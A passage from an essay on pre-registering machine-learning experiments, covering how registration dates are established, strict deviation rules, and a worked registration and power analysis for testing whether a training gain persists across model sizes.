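Cacioli's plan has the strongest kind of date because an outside registry, the Open Science Framework, supplied it. Blandfort and Pawar put their plan in the code repository they released with their paper, so readers can compare the plan with the results. However, the dates in a repository's history normally come from the author's computer, and an author can rewrite that history before publishing it. The date is independent only if the repository was already public or the hosting service recorded the upload. Shi and colleagues count an experiment as pre-registered if they fixed and recorded its predictions, settings and decision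 rules before running it, which doesn't require an outside record.

Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, kept the plans in local files with timestamps and hashes, and states that these are not a third-party registry. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. It can therefore show that a plan hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not when it was recorded. *Kathleen Writes* (2026), a paper on generating text without the usual attention mechanism, also includes its own registry of experiments, among them a five-point scaling run.

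A failed prediction makes a weak time stamp more believable, because someone inventing a prediction afterwards is unlikely to choose one that failed. Fukushima studied groups of 32 copies of an eight-billion-parameter model that exchanged messages about whether a claim was true. Fukushima's registered prediction was that the groups would stop settling on the wrong answer once each agent read fewer than about 6.4 of the other 31. Over 1,414 runs, the rate of wrong consensus from mostly wrong starting positions fell from 98 to 75 percent as agents read fewer of the others, but never reached the registered threshold of 20 percent.

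Fukushima also compared this model with a 70-billion-parameter model on bias toward agreeing with a claim regardless of what it asserts. On a scale where 1 means no bias, the estimates were 1.94 for this model and 1.03 for the 70-billion-parameter one. But the interval for the difference starts at 0.00, and the models come from different generations, so the comparison can't establish that size removes the bias.

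Publishing the hash of a locally stored plan on an outside site before the experiment would independently date the plan without revealing its contents. A team that posts several hashes would also need to number the plans and eventually account for all of them. Otherwise, it could reveal only the successful plan.

Even a registry's date doesn't rule out an earlier, unreported run, and Cacioli's entire sweep took less than two days. Training logs held by an outside service, like those Marin publishes, would make such a run harder to hide.

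### A rule that downgrades every claim

Researchers also need to decide in advance how a deviation from the plan will affect their claims. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four registered studies of automated searches for better harnesses. A harness is everything around a model with fixed weights that affects its score, such as prompts, token limits and the code that reads its answers. Xu and Chen dated the first three plans with repository commits, hashes and times, and also registered the fourth on the Open Science Framework. Under the fourth study's unusually strict rule, any recorded deviation would make every claim merely descriptive.

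They had promised to commit a list of hashes, one for each request to a model, before the first call on their replication data. Instead, they computed the hashes just before each evaluation and saved them on the rented machine. They disclosed this beforehand as an addendum, not a deviation. After they had seen all the results, a review by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that it was a deviation under their own rule. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but five of the 12 claims were no longer labeled as having met their criteria.

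One of the affected results came from searches on examples where one answer was four times as common as the other. In all four tests, the harnesses found this way recognised the rarer answer less often than harnesses found with balanced examples. The missing list is no reason to think this estimate is wrong, but it leaves outsiders with one fewer way to check that the requests had not changed.

The rule stops authors from excusing convenient departures from their plans, and Xu and Chen applied it against their own interest. But it treats a record-keeping lapse as harshly as a change of metric, which gives authors a reason to avoid calling anything a deviation. A better rule would downgrade only the claims that a deviation could affect. In their first study, Xu and Chen allowed changes that did not affect the requests, scoring or order of calls, as long as they wrote a note and reproduced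 the recorded hashes in a trial run.

A strict rule worked well in the third study, which had required at least 1,000 test questions for a confirmatory result. One benchmark had 977, so its results remained exploratory.

### A model registration for a lasting gain

None of these plans tests whether a training technique's gain survives as models grow, although several published gains have shrunk in larger models. The registration below is for a claim that a gain survives. It assumes that the technique reduced loss by 0.06 in pilot runs at 0.1 billion parameters, and it counts the gain as surviving if the reduction is at least half as large at 10 billion.

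| Field | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Sizes | 0.1, 0.32, 1, 3.2 and 10 billion parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter |
| Seeds | Three per size for the technique and three for the baseline, with their numbers listed |
| Checkpoint | The final one, after the learning rate has completed its planned fall |
| Metric | Loss on one named held-out dataset; the gain is the baseline's loss minus the technique's |
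| Tuning | The same number of trial runs for both methods at 0.1 and 1 billion parameters, judged on separate text, and the same procedure for setting the other sizes |
| Analysis | A straight line through the gains, plotted against the base-10 logarithm of model size |
| Decision | "Lasts" if the whole 95 percent interval for the slope is above −0.015 and the interval for the gain at 10 billion is above zero; "fades" if the slope's whole interval is below −0.015; otherwise "inconclusive" |
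| Failed runs | One restart from the last good checkpoint at half the learning rate, for either method; report any second failure |
| Missing sizes | Without results for both methods at 10 billion, the claim covers only the sizes completed |
| Deviations | A change to the sizes, checkpoint, metric or tuning after seeing any result makes the affected claim exploratory |

The limit of −0.015 comes from the definition of "lasting": a loss of 0.03 between 0.1 and 10 billion parameters, which is two tenfold increases, equals 0.015 per tenfold increase. An "inconclusive" verdict is necessary because a slope that doesn't differ significantly from zero may only reflect noisy runs, as in Blandfort and Pawar's scale comparison.

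The separate condition at 10 billion parameters guards against missing a drop at the largest size that a straight-line fit would understate. If the gain were 0.06 at the four smaller sizes and 0.03 at the largest, the fitted slope would be only −0.012. The paper should therefore report all five gains as well as the slope.

If the technique's runs at 10 billion parameters fail again after the restart, the team should report that the technique failed there under the registered settings, and it cannot claim that the gain holds at that size. If the baseline fails, the team cannot measure a gain at that size and must not count the failure as a win for the technique. Dropping every unstable run would hide cases like HybridNorm, which failed to train only at the larger size.

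### How many runs the decision needs

The standard error of the slope is

SE = σ / √(n · Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where σ is the noise in one measured gain, n is the number of seeds per size, xᵢ is the logarithm of each size and x̄ is the average of those logarithms. For the five sizes, in billions of parameters, the logarithms are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their squares add up to 2.5. If σ is 0.01, one seed per size gives 0.01/√2.5, or 0.0063 per tenfold increase in size. A gain is the difference between two losses, so this assumes that seeds cause a standard deviation of about 0.007 in each loss.

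The next table compares possible designs. The fourth column gives the chance that the slope interval lies entirely above −0.015 if the true gain is the same at every size. The compute figures include both methods but not tuning, and assume 6 FLOPs per parameter per token.

| Design | Standard error | 95 percent interval | Chance of passing | Compute, in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sizes, one seed | 0.0063 | ±0.012 | 66% | 2.7 × 10^22 |
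| Five sizes, three seeds | 0.0037 | ±0.007 | 98% | 8.0 × 10^22 |
| Five sizes, three seeds, but one at 10 billion | 0.0044 | ±0.009 | 93% | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| Four sizes, one seed, without 10 billion | 0.0089 | ±0.018 | 39% | 2.7 × 10^21 |

Dropping the largest size saves 90 percent of the compute, but it widens the interval so much that even exactly the same gain at every size would be inconclusive. A team that has to cut compute should first drop the extra seeds at 10 billion parameters. This saves 60 percent of the full design's compute and raises the standard error only from 0.0037 to 0.0044, although the gain at that size then depends on one pair of runs.

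The figures also depend on the team already knowing the noise. If it didn't, and ran one seed per size, it would have to estimate the noise from the scatter of five points around the line, and the interval would widen to ±0.020. That is wider than the limit, so a flat result could not pass. With three seeds at every size, the team could estimate the noise directly, and the interval would be about ±0.008.

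Before registering, the team should simulate the complete decision rule on artificial results, as Fukushima's experiment shows. The theory behind the prediction described where groups would eventually settle, but each run lasted only eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds using the theory's own assumptions, wrong consensus was still at 67 percent near the predicted threshold, so the registered test would have failed there even if the theory had been right.

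Using loss as the metric also makes this registration harder to pass than it may appear. Suppose a technique always reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.25. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, that saving lowers the loss by about 0.063 at 0.1 billion parameters but only 0.012 at 10 billion, because the curve flattens. The slope would be about −0.025, and the rule would probably return "fades" even though the technique saves the same proportion of compute at every size.

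A team making a claim about compute should therefore register the compute saving as its metric and convert each gain in loss to a saving before fitting the line. On the same curve, noise of 0.01 in loss corresponds to about 3.5 percent of compute at the smallest size and 20 percent at the largest, so runs with extra seeds become most useful at 10 billion parameters, where they also take the most compute.
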